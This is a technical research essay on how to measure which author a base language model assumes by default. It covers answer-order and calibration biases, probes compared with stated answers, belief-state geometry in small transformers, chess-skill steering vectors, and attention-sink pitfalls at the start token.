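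Averaging the probabilities from the two option orders can also hide a real preference. Suppose a model's odds for "yes" over "no" are 3 to 1 based on content alone, a probability of 75%, and labeling an answer "A" multiplies its odds by 4. With "yes" as option A the odds are 12 to 1, or 92%, and with "yes" as option B they are 3 to 4, or 43%. The average of the two probabilities is 68%. If the label multiplied the odds by 100, the average would be 51% and the preference would almost disappear. Averaging the logarithms of the odds recovers 3 to 1 in both cases, provided the label multiplies the odds by the same factor in each order. Some of the uniformity in the most biased models may therefore come from averaging probabilities, but that doesn't reinstate the original description of the default author.

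A finding by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could also explain that portrait. Models with near-uniform answers look most aligned with the groups whose answers are most evenly spread. In the Pew polls, these groups are people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants, and Catholics. People aged 65 or over have the least evenly spread answers of any age group, as do widowed people among marital statuses.

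The size of this artefact can be calculated from figures in *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026). For 59 Pew questions on economic issues, each with four options, the distance between answers spread evenly across the options and those of the US public is 0.547. On Santurkar and colleagues' scale, random answers would therefore score 0.82, about as well as their base models did on their larger set of questions. Random answers would score 0.83 when compared with those of very conservative Americans and 0.74 with those of very liberal ones, so they would look conservative.

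### Content-free calibration

Shuffling the answers corrects for a bias toward certain letters or positions, but not toward certain words. If the possible answers are "man" and "woman", one may be more probable just because it is more common in text. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem when GPT-3 is used to sort texts into categories. In one test with 14 equally common categories, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

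Their remedy is to measure the bias with an input that has no content, then divide it out. For a prompt that labels film reviews as positive or negative, it works as follows:

1. Write the prompt as usual, with its format and worked examples. Theirs labelled "Subpar acting" as negative and "Beautiful film" as positive.
2. Put "N/A" in place of the review to be judged and read the probabilities. They got 61.8% for "Positive", so "Negative" had 38.2%.
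3. Put the real review in and read the probabilities again. Suppose they are 55% and 45%.
4. Divide each probability by its content-free value, which gives 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18.
5. Choose the label with the larger result, here "Negative". Rescaled to sum to 1, the results are 43% and 57%.

Zhao and colleagues averaged the content-free probabilities over three inputs: "N/A", a placeholder for a masked word, and an empty string. The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. They stress that the bias depends on the whole prompt, so changing the format or the order of examples requires a new measurement.

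Dividing by the content-free answer assumes that the right answer without content is an even split. This is reasonable for film reviews, but for the default author it removes the preference we want to measure. Suppose the prompt is "The writer of this text is a", with no text supplied, and the model gives "man" 62% and "woman" 38%. The gap may come partly from how common the two words are and partly from a learned prior about who writes. Calibrating on the empty text would remove both effects by setting each word to 50%.

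One needs a baseline that keeps the answer words and the format but removes the question about the writer. If a similar sentence about an unrelated choice gives 55% and 45%, dividing by those figures leaves 57% for "man". The result depends on the unrelated sentence, so it seems wise to try several and report the range.

An input can also look empty but still carry information. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model must judge whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the sentence and the question, the model leans toward "yes", perhaps because the two strings match. "N/A" also gives a base model a hint about the author, because people write it in forms and spreadsheets.

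### Open answers from base models

Grief-Albert and colleagues wrote each question as a line in an interview and let the model write the participant's reply instead of choosing an answer letter. They collected 100 replies per question from three base models (Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Olmo 3) and from their post-trained versions. Another language model then matched each reply to one of the four survey options.

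The base models came closer to the human answers than their post-trained versions did in every comparison. With no information about the participant, their Wasserstein distances from the US public were 0.386 to 0.398, against 0.547 for uniform answers, so these base models had some information about what people think. Their total variation distances, which ignore how far apart the options are, were 0.236 to 0.253, at best slightly better than the 0.251 for uniform answers. They seem to have put probability in roughly the right region of the scale without getting the individual options right.

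The format affected the results even for a single model. When Grief-Albert and colleagues read letter probabilities from the base version of Qwen3-14B, its error rose to nearly that of uniform answers. Anyone who used only letter probabilities would have concluded that the model had no information about these opinions.

Open answers have their own problems. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 74% of replies, and each base model's average rate of unusable replies was between 13% and 21%. The interview format also implies a particular kind of author, someone taking part in an interview about household finances.

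A base model may not answer a bare question, so the format of the prompt needs some care. QSTN's *Guide*, the manual of a survey package for language models, asks a small Qwen base model what it would most enjoy on a quiet afternoon. Without a cue to answer, the model continues the text with more survey instructions. When the prompt ends with the word "Answer" and an open bracket, the model outputs "A", which stands for reading a book. The guide reports a probability of 0.658 for that letter but doesn't reorder the options, so the result may reflect a bias toward the letter A rather than a preference for reading.

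Other recent work supports using base models as stand-ins for people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models on transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. The base models nearly always predicted the participants' responses better than their post-trained versions did. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that post-trained models often gave one fixed answer for a given persona, even though they could estimate the spread of human answers quite accurately when asked. However, a model's estimate of what the public thinks needn't match the views held by the authors it writes as.

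*SimBench* (2025) reports that base models are more accurate on questions where people disagree widely, and post-trained models are more accurate where people agree. This result needs more caution, because a model that spread its answers almost evenly across the options, whatever the question, would also be more accurate where people disagree.

Binz and colleagues also put details such as the participant's age, gender, nationality and education before each transcript. This hardly changed how well any model predicted that participant's behaviour, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. Either such details are only weakly related to behaviour in these experiments, or the models make little use of them. In both cases, we can't assume that naming an author in the prompt makes the predictions fit that author.

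### Models that name themselves as a chatbot

Another direct question is "Who are you?" *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that 36 of 102 surveyed models gave the name of a different model on at least one prompt. DeepSeek V3 said it was ChatGPT, and Kimi K2.5 said it was Claude. When asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 said it was ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another.

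*Who do LLMs self identify as* attributes this to models' training text. After ChatGPT's release, most descriptions of an AI assistant described ChatGPT, so a model trained to be "an assistant" tended to claim that OpenAI had made it. As text about and by other chatbots spread, the name a model gave came to depend on context, including the language of the prompt. The same discussion mentions a common rival explanation, distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs.

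The models named in these examples are chat models, so their answers aren't the defaults of base models. For a base model, the corpus explanation would be another selection effect. Since late 2022 the web has contained many transcripts in which an assistant is asked its name, often with the answer "ChatGPT". A base model that continues such a transcript should give that name a high probability, but that wouldn't mean it gives a chatbot author a high probability when the prompt is empty.

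Good evidence of base models doing this is hard to find. In *I thought this was a base model*, a user on the model-sharing site Hugging Face complains that a model released as "base" denies its own abilities like an assistant, but the post includes none of the model's output. Even in a clear case, the cause might be assistant dialogues that the developers mixed into the later part of pretraining.

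The most careful test, *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), found instead that pretraining barely taught a base model to deny having an inner life. It followed OLMo 2 1B, a small model with public training data, through four trillion tokens of pretraining. The researchers had expected chatbot text in the data to teach the model the stock denial that begins "As an AI language model, I don't have", but at the end of pretraining it gave the next word "access" a probability of 0.96 and "feelings" only 0.0013. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues, then multiplied the probability of such denials by roughly 200.

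The researchers attribute the high figure for "access" to ordinary English. That seems uncertain, because "I don't have access to real-time information" is also a stock chatbot sentence. But other evidence supports their conclusion that chatbot text in the corpus didn't make the denial a default. When the base model described itself as an AI in the first person, 74% of the cases were inside a story. A base model can write as a chatbot when the context calls for one, even if a chatbot isn't its usual author.

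### When the answer and the activations disagree

When a model is asked who wrote a given text, its answer can be checked against the true author. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The texts were short chat messages, segments of newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters. Each text's score was the log probability of the answer "AI" minus that of "human", averaged over both orders of the two options.

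He compared these answers with probes, simple classifiers that he trained to predict the author type from the models' activations. He measured success with d′, which is 0 when human and AI texts get the same scores on average. It is about 1 when the two averages are one standard deviation apart, and negative when human texts get the more AI-like scores.

| Texts | Probes, median d′ | Base models' answers, range of d′ |
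|---|---|---|
| 300 chat messages | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 |
| 103 newspaper segments | 2.66 | −0.36 to 0.60 |
| 238 textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.12 to 1.64 |

The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but most of the answers were close to chance or worse. On the chat messages, all six base models were slightly worse than chance at ranking the texts. The order of the options also had a large effect on some models' answers. OLMo 2 answered "AI" for 89% of the chat messages with one order and for none of them with the other. Post-training lowered d′ by a further 0.34 on average.

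So an answer about authorship can differ from what the model represents. Someone with labelled examples could work out the author from the activations, but that isn't enough to show that the models had identified who wrote each text. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did as well as the probes or better, so the probes may have picked up little more than vocabulary. Probes that Laubrock trained on newspaper text even ranked the chat messages in the wrong order.

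The gap also isn't universal. Laubrock asked the same models whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true. Probes on the base models separated true from false perfectly. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models also answered perfectly, but the Apertus base model's answers tended to be reversed, with a d′ of −0.88.

A further experiment tested how the models use a prior that the prompt states outright. Laubrock told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts in the study came from an AI. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of "AI" are the log-odds of the stated share plus a term for the evidence in the text. Changing the share from 20% to 80% should therefore raise the log-odds for every text by

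$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} = \ln 16 \approx 2.77.$$

The base models' log-odds moved by only 0.18 to 1.40, between 6% and 51% of the full 2.77. After post-training, five of the six models moved by more than that. Part of the difference is due to scale, because the base models' log-odds also varied little between texts. The stated share had a considerable effect relative to that variation.

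Given this result, an answer of 60% should not be read as a default weight of 0.6. If a learned prior influenced the answer as weakly as the stated prior did, a true weight of 0.9 could produce an answer anywhere from about 54% to 75%. It is not known whether learned and stated priors work alike.

A little training can also change the answers a great deal. After fine-tuning that included 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of news texts, OLMo 2 reached a d′ of 4.28 on new articles from the same source. The same training made its answers on the chat messages worse than chance, with a d′ of −0.58.

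### Controls for any question about the author

- Put the options in every order, or in a large random selection of orders if there are too many. Report the result for each order, and average log-odds rather than probabilities.
- Ask the question in at least three wordings. Post-training changed d′ by 0.43 on average in Laubrock's 18 comparisons, but moving the question in front of the text altered that change by 0.30. Only 8 of the 18 showed a decline with all three of his prompts.
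- Measure the bias toward each answer word with several content-free inputs. Remove the question about the author and keep the answer words, so that the correction doesn't delete the default.
- Use several formats, such as lettered options, written-out answers, an interview and a line for the author's name. Each format selects its own writers, so a result that appears in only one of them probably belongs to the format.
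- Record how much probability the valid answers receive in total. Laubrock left conditions below 30% out of his statistical comparisons, because rescaling a few per cent to 100% magnifies noise.
- Compare every result with uniform answers, and include some questions to which nearly all people give the same answer. If the model splits evenly on whether the writer gave birth last year, its even split on politics means nothing.

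## Testing internal readings where the true prior is known

Laubrock's probes separated human from AI texts well, but it remained unclear whether the networks had inferred who wrote them. Any attempt to read a default author from activations raises the same doubt. Suppose a probe at the start token of a base model gives academics a weight of 0.3. Nobody knows the model's actual weight, so we can't check this estimate. If it is wrong, the error could come from the probe, the choice of author types, or the network.

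It therefore makes sense to test the method first on a network trained on data from a process the researcher wrote. The researcher then knows how common each source is and how it generates tokens, so Bayes' rule gives the exact probability of each source after any sequence. If a reading fails this test, we have little reason to trust it on real text.

### Two coins

Someone has two coins in a bag. Coin A lands heads with probability 0.8 and coin B with probability 0.4. Before each sequence they draw one coin, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and flip it until the sequence ends. The coin stands for the author, and a network trained on these sequences receives only the heads and tails.

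A perfect predictor gives heads a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68 on the first flip. If heads comes up, the weight on coin A rises to 0.56/0.68 = 0.82. If tails comes up, it falls to 0.14/0.32 = 0.44.

| Flips so far | Weight on coin A | Chance of heads next | Chance of heads next, single coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| Heads | 0.82 | 0.729 | 0.680 |
| Tails | 0.44 | 0.575 | 0.680 |
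| Heads, heads | 0.90 | 0.761 | 0.680 |

The last column is for a bag containing one coin that lands heads 68% of the time. The first prediction is the same as for the two-coin bag, but the probability of two heads in a row is 0.462 instead of 0.496. So the first-token distribution alone can't identify the prior, or even show whether there is more than one source. Similarly, a model's probabilities for the first word of a document are equally consistent with one kind of writer who varies their openings and with several kinds who each open differently.

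If we already know how each coin behaves, the 0.68 probability of heads determines the prior, because only a weight of 0.7 on coin A produces it. Without that knowledge, even the probabilities of two-flip sequences aren't enough. An equal mixture of coins that land heads about 86.3% and 49.7% of the time gives every two-flip sequence the same probability as coins A and B do. The two bags first differ at the third flip, where the probability of three heads is 0.378 for A and B and 0.383 for the other pair. Detecting that gap at two standard errors would take about 33,000 sampled sequences. In general, a bag of K coins has K unknown biases and K − 1 unknown weights, and identifying them all takes sequences of at least 2K − 1 flips.

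### Belief states in a small transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a trained network's activations contain weights like those in the table. They generated data from hidden Markov models, the kind of process Xie and colleagues used. Their main example, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens.

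An ideal observer knows the rules of the process but not its current state, and keeps a probability for each state. This set of probabilities is the belief state, written as a row vector η. For each token x there is a matrix $T^{(x)}$, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. After receiving x, the observer's new belief is

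$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The two coins are a special case with two states that the process can never leave. The matrix for heads has 0.8 and 0.4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It turns the prior (0.7, 0.3) into (0.56, 0.12), and dividing by 0.68 gives (0.82, 0.18).

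Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 sequences. They recorded its residual stream, the vector of activations that each layer reads and adds to, at every position of every possible input sequence. They paired each vector *a* with the ideal observer's belief *b*, then used linear regression to find the matrix *W* and vector *c* that brought *Wa* + *c* closest to *b* on average.

A belief about three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. When Shai and colleagues applied the fitted map to the 64-dimensional activations, very nearly the same fractal appeared, although the model was never given the states or beliefs during training.

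A regression with 64 inputs might produce the fractal by accident, so the controls matter. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the activations, the fitted map sent every point to the centre of the triangle. When they fitted the map on 20% of the data, the error on the other 80% was about the same. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, and the map's error fell as the network's predictions improved.

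A second process showed that the activations hold more information than the next-token prediction. The process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. An observer can be in 36 belief states, many of which imply the same probabilities for the next token. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (R² is the share of variation accounted for, so 1 is a perfect match). For distances between next-token predictions, the R² was only 0.31. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers joined the activations of all layers, so probing just the final layer could miss an author variable that doesn't affect the next word.

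A failed linear probe also doesn't prove that the information is absent. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts this second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

These experiments established that the beliefs are present in the activations, but did not explain how the network computes them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes that attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, builds up the geometry.

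### Mixtures, where the component stands for the author

Mess3 is a single source whose state keeps changing, so it isn't much like the author of a document, who usually stays the same from beginning to end. In *the geometry of nonergodic composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai study the case where the source stays fixed. They combine several processes into one, with the active process chosen at the start of each sequence and never changed, and give a speaker's identity as an example of such a choice.

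An observer now has two things to infer, namely which component is active and what state it is in. If $w_k$ is the weight on component k and $\eta_k$ is the belief about its state supposing that it is the active one, the full belief is the list

$$(w_1\eta_1,\; w_2\eta_2,\; \ldots,\; w_K\eta_K).$$

Each component's pattern therefore grows and shrinks with its weight. As evidence for one component accumulates, its pattern approaches full size and the others shrink toward zero. The entries for a component sum to its weight, which is the quantity to estimate when measuring an author default.

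Ray and colleagues trained transformers on a mixture of two Mess3 processes with different settings. A linear map recovered the full beliefs on held-out contexts with an R² of about 0.985. For an untrained network, the R² was about 0.45, presumably because even random weights preserve some information about earlier tokens. A probe's score therefore means little without an untrained network's score for comparison. Ray and colleagues add that the patterns are clearest when training starts from small weights, so they may be less clear in other networks.

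Outputs show the same kind of inference. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, trained transformers on sequences from N biased coins and tested them on a fair one. Under the Bayesian mixture, the loss on the fair coin should rise at first. With three equally common coins that land heads 25%, 50% and 75% of the time, the first predicted probability of heads is 0.5, which is right for the fair coin. After one head it is 0.583, because the head makes the 75% coin more likely, and the average loss on a fair coin increases from 0.693 to 0.707. More flips then bring the loss back down. The trained networks closely followed the predicted curves, so the other coins in the training data affected their predictions for the fair coin.

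Real authors also have several properties at once, such as a profession and a political opinion. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained networks on data in which five independent hidden factors together produced each token. Tracking every combination of states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each factor separately takes 10. The trained networks used about 10, with a separate subspace for each factor. When the factors weren't independent, the networks still represented them separately at first, which made their predictions less accurate, and only later expanded the representations. If base models do something similar, separate readings for "doctor" and "conservative" might both be accurate, but multiplying them could give the wrong weight for conservative doctors.

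Some documents, such as forum threads, have more than one writer. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the joint output of two processes that respond to each other. Linear probes recovered the beliefs about each process with an R² of at least 0.992. The researchers then replaced the belief about one process with a belief from a different sequence, which closed about 98% of the gap between the original predictions and those the new belief implied. This intervention is stronger evidence than a probe because it shows that the network uses the representation. Some other processes were harder to steer this way.

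### The reading before any evidence

At the start token, an ideal observer's belief is just the prior. These experiments give little information about how well a map can read the prior there. In the 2024 study, Shai and colleagues fitted one map to all positions together, and an average error over many sequences can hide a bad reading at the first position.

Their main example would be a poor test in any case. Mess3 treats its three states symmetrically, so the correct starting belief is one third for each, at the centre of the triangle. The map also put every point there after shuffling left nothing to learn, so a correct reading at the start would look the same as no reading at all. The two-component example of Ray and colleagues has a similar weakness, because each component has a prior of one half. Testing whether a method can measure a default requires an uneven prior, such as the 0.7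 and 0.3 of the coins.

There is also a theoretical reason for caution. A recurrent network carries a single state from token to token, and that state must hold everything about the past that the network needs for later predictions. Shai and colleagues say it is much less obvious that this applies to transformers. A transformer can look back at all earlier tokens from each position, so it could apply the prior later, using its trained weights, while the activations at the start token contain only what is needed to predict 0.68.

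Fortunately, later readings can also give the prior. For an ideal observer, the average weight after one flip equals the weight before it:

$$0.68 \times 0.82 + 0.32 \times 0.44 = 0.70.$$

One can sample many short texts from the model, read the author weights early in each, and average those weights. This relies on the martingale property, which large language models may violate, so that property needs checking too.

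A suitable check would take little compute. One could train small networks on the two coins with priors of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for coin A, fit a map using only positions after the first few flips, and apply it at the start token. If the readings there aren't near 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, but averages of later readings are, then the start token is the wrong position for reading the prior. Several networks are necessary because each has only one prior, and one correct reading could be luck.

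### Chess players of different strengths

Chess offers a partly controlled test. Online games come with the players' Elo ratings, which are higher for stronger players, so a researcher can count how common each level is in the training data. But nobody can write down the exact probability that a player rated 1,600 makes a given move.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, to predict the next character in 16 million chess game records. The records contained only the moves, so to predict a player's mistakes, the models needed some estimate of the player's strength based on the moves so far.

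He first tried to predict White's exact rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35. The average error was 150 points, but the same method on an untrained network was off by only 215, since most of the players were rated between 1,550 and 1,900. He then tried to predict only whether White was rated below 1,550 or above 2,050.

| Network | Probe accuracy, trained | Probe accuracy, untrained |
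|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 88.6% | 70.2% |
| 16 layers | 90.5% | 69.3% |

To test whether the networks used this information, Karvonen averaged their activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. He then added this "skill vector" to the networks' activations during play, or subtracted it. The networks played Stockfish, a chess program, at its weakest level. Each figure below comes from 5,000 games, with a draw counted as half a win.

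| Network and starting position | Win rate, unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Both networks play much worse when a game starts with 20 random moves. Karvonen suggests that they treat the random moves as evidence of weak players and so predict more weak moves. In support of this, his probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. For the 16-layer network, adding the skill vector recovered 26.5 of the 52.9 percentage points lost in win rate.

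The explanation is plausible, but the 99.4% is weaker evidence than it looks. The probe could output only two labels, and Karvonen had trained it on human games that don't begin with random moves. Unfamiliar positions may also cause part of the drop, since they would be hard for the network whatever players it assumed. Still, random moves are another context that only seems neutral, because a weak player is far more likely to make them than a strong one. Anyone who used random boards to measure the default would conclude that the network assumes beginners, although the average rating in its training games was 1,690.

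Karvonen's probe doesn't measure the model's default assumption about skill at move one either. He trained it on the middle of games because skill is hard to judge earlier, and he left out players rated between 1,550 and 2,050, who made up most of the data. A better test would compare a probe reading from the opening moves with the full distribution of player ratings.

A later paper, *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), examines what happens inside a different chess model, Maia-2, when it predicts a weak player's moves. Maia-2 is a transformer that predicts human moves and receives the player's rating as an input, so the study does not replicate Karvonen's probe. The researchers chose positions where the model predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones. They trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to a particular piece, and the probes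 averaged about 96% accuracy at every rating.

They then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, to output the best move. In the lowest rating band, accuracy on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The model apparently still represents the threats when it predicts a player who overlooks them. Likewise, a weak answer from a base model that is assuming its default author is poor evidence of what it could produce if it assumed a different one.

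### From known processes to real authors

Much of the procedure carries over to language models. Researchers can compare a probe's results with those from an untrained network and from shuffled labels, test the probe on held-out data, examine all layers, and intervene on the activations to see if the output changes as predicted. There is also evidence that large models track hidden states linearly, as small ones do. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six open models with long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear maps recovered the belief states with best R² values between 0.83 and 0.99.

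The test conditions were favorable, though. Each prompt had 20,000 letters, and the main results use only positions after the first 15,000, by which point the predictions had settled. A default has to be measured from little or no context, and these readings were worst near the beginning of a prompt, where the recovered patterns were visibly coarser.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary language while keeping an exact answer to compare with. He had a base model write the text while he steered it at every token in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. The direction was the hidden variable, and it stayed the same for about 20 tokens on average before changing to a neighbouring one. He then trained a new 110-million-parameter network on the text alone and fitted a linear map from its activations to the ideal observer's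 beliefs.

The R² was 0.49, far below the values for purely synthetic data. The map identified the current state for 57.7% of tokens. Even the ideal observer, with full access to the steered model, was right for only 76.2%, so most of the map's errors were unavoidable. Without a known process to provide this comparison, one might conclude that the network missed the variable more than 40% of the time.

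One of his control networks was trained on text whose variable jumped to any of the other seven states instead of moving around the ring. A probe of this network still reached an R² of 0.41 on the original text. A probe of another control, trained on unsteered text, had a low R² but guessed the state correctly more often than chance. So a probe can find a variable partly through features that a network learned for other reasons.

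The largest obstacle is that there is no agreed list of states for real authors. In each belief-state experiment, the researcher could calculate the correct beliefs and fit the map to them. For a base model, the researcher has to choose the list of states and has no true probabilities to fit a map to. Shai and colleagues also expect the beliefs needed for natural language to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could only store them in compressed form.

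Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any joint process can be described as agents responding to each other, whether or not agents produced it, so the mathematics doesn't give us a list of writers either. Finding that activations divide neatly into parts that look like separate writers doesn't by itself show that separate writers are the right description.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched an ordinary language model, Gemma-2-9B, without a list. He looked for groups of features whose activations formed triangles or similar shapes, as beliefs about a few states would. In five of the 13 candidates, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Only one of those five also did well when he steered the model toward a corner of the shape and checked the text it produced.

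That candidate seems to distinguish first, second and third person, which is at least related to who is speaking. But its predictive advantage disappeared in the interior of the triangle, where a belief divided among several states would be. The steering test was also a weak filter, since one group of randomly chosen features scored higher than seven of the eight real candidates that Levinson steered.

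## Reading author variables inside base models

Levinson searched Gemma without starting from a list of author types. More commonly, researchers choose one attribute of writers, collect texts by writers who have it and writers who lack it, and look for a direction in the activations that separates the two groups. This direction captures much less than a full belief state, but the method works on any base model with public weights.

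### The procedure

Suppose we want to know how much probability a base model gives to the author being a doctor when the context doesn't say who is writing. Labellers must be able to check the attribute in real documents. They can check whether a user is a doctor on the many forums that verify this, but they can't check whether a writer is trustworthy, because nobody keeps records of that.

The main danger when collecting the texts is confusing topic with author. Doctors write about medicine more than other people do, so a direction fitted to a careless sample may only separate medical texts from texts on other subjects. Laubrock paired each human text with AI texts on the same subject and kept each group together when he split the data for training and testing, so a probe couldn't score well by recognizing a subject it had already seen. He also cut the chat messages to their first 25 words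 because the human and AI messages differed in length. For doctors, one could use posts by doctors and patients from the same threads and hold out whole threads for testing.

The next step is to run the model on these texts, record its activations *h* at some layer, and fit a direction. A logistic probe estimates the probability that the writer is a doctor as

$$p(\text{doctor} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

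*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) gives a standard method for choosing *w* and *b*. The method minimizes the average negative log-probability of the correct labels plus a penalty α‖w‖², with α tuned on held-out data. The paper takes *h* from the last token of each sentence. It uses six base models and excludes instruction-tuned ones because instruction tuning changes next-token probabilities in ways that would confound the results.

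The alternative is a difference of means, which was how Karvonen made his chess skill vector:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{doctor}} - \bar h_{\text{other}}.$$

The two methods usually give different directions. If both groups' activations have the same covariance matrix Σ, the best direction for telling the groups apart is Σ⁻¹v rather than v. A probe may therefore rely on dimensions where the groups differ only slightly but activations vary little within each group. These dimensions help with classification but may have little effect on the output.

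With a direction in hand, one reads w·h + b at the same layer in contexts that say little about the author. Then one steers, to find out whether the direction affects the text:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Here μ is the average length of the activations at that layer, so c = 0.5 adds a vector half as long as a typical activation. The model writes texts from neutral contexts with and without this addition, and a labeller counts the authors in each set. Repeating this with random vectors of the same length is a useful control, since any large enough addition will change the text somehow.

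Steering is necessary because a network may represent something without using it. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) fits probes for nine features of style, including sentence length and hedging, and treats a high probe score as insufficient evidence that the model uses the feature. Laubrock's geometric explanation is that the direction that best separates two classes may be almost at right angles to the direction the output depends on. Moving along the first direction then hardly changes the output, however accurate the probe is.

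### The start token is the same in every document

Nobody can train a probe to distinguish authors at the start token, though it is the obvious place to read a default because the model has no other evidence there. Attention in these models covers only the current and earlier positions, so the first position attends only to itself. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that the activations there depend only on the first token at every layer. If every text begins with the start token, texts by doctors and patients have exactly the same activations at that position.

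The difference of means is then a vector of zeros, which is an obvious failure. A logistic probe's failure is harder to notice. Since nothing distinguishes the texts, the probe can only learn the share of training texts written by doctors. Its output will be 10% if one labelled text in ten is by a doctor and 50% if half are, even for an untrained network. The output therefore reflects the choice of training set, not the model's default.

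Putting several start tokens in a row doesn't help either. Gu and colleagues prove that all the copies have identical activations under most of the usual methods of encoding position. In models without a start token, the first position holds the first word or part of a word, so its activations differ between documents. But a probe there amounts to a lookup table of first words.

So the probe has to be trained on later positions, where the texts differ. Applying it at the start token assumes that the direction represents the same thing there.

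### Why the first position is unusual

That assumption is doubtful because the first token often acts as an attention sink, a position that receives a large share of attention whatever it contains. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) measured the attention from the last token, averaged over 256 texts of 4,096 tokens each. In all but the two lowest layers, the first token often received more than half of that attention.

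Gu and colleagues count an attention head (one of the units that move information between positions) as having a sink if the first token receives more than 30% of its attention on average. By this measure, 99% of the heads in the base version of Llama 3 8B had a sink, and 91% still did when random tokens replaced the text. One reason is that a head's attention weights must sum to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when nothing is useful. When Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention without this constraint, sinks didn't appear. The first token is a convenient place for attention that a head has no use for, because every later token can attend to it, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out.

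The sink affects a probe because the first token's activation vector is far longer than the others from an early layer of Llama 3 8B onward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary activations have a length of 10, and that doctors and patients differ by 2 along the probe's direction. If the first token's activation has a length of 500 and a cosine of only 0.02 with that direction, it produces a reading of 10, which is five times the difference between the groups but unrelated to whether the author is a doctor.

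Rescaling the vector to an ordinary length doesn't solve this. According to Gu and colleagues, the extra length is concentrated in a few dimensions, so rescaling keeps those large and shrinks the rest. If the author direction lies mostly in the other dimensions, rescaling will also shrink any author information.

The start token is an unlikely place to store the default author, even though later tokens attend to it so heavily. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors, which contain the information that attention passes on, were much shorter than those of other tokens. They conclude that the sink mainly absorbs surplus attention and contributes little content. Still, a fixed vector would be a reasonable place to keep a prior, which is the same for every document, and even a small one could shift a prediction.

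The next few tokens are safer, but they all come at the beginning of a text, and the model may represent that too. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, give an example from a post-trained model, Gemma 3 4B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into separate features, to compare the model answering as an assistant, playing a role and writing a story. About 60% of the features found only in stories failed a further test, in which the model continued a given story opening instead of starting a story on request. These features seem to be related to starting a story, not to storytelling in general.

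Danilov and colleagues also reworded the prompts while keeping the speaker the same, and dropped features that didn't persist across the rewordings. To check for a default author in a similar way, researchers could take probe readings after many different neutral openings and at several early positions. If the reading changes with position while the text still gives no information about the writer, the probe is probably picking up something other than the assumed author.

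### Where the probe's zero comes from

Researchers usually train a probe on equal numbers of texts from each class, so a reading of zero means even odds in that artificial population. If doctors write only 10% of real documents, the log-odds need a correction of

$$\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} - \ln\frac{0.5}{0.5} \approx -2.2.$$

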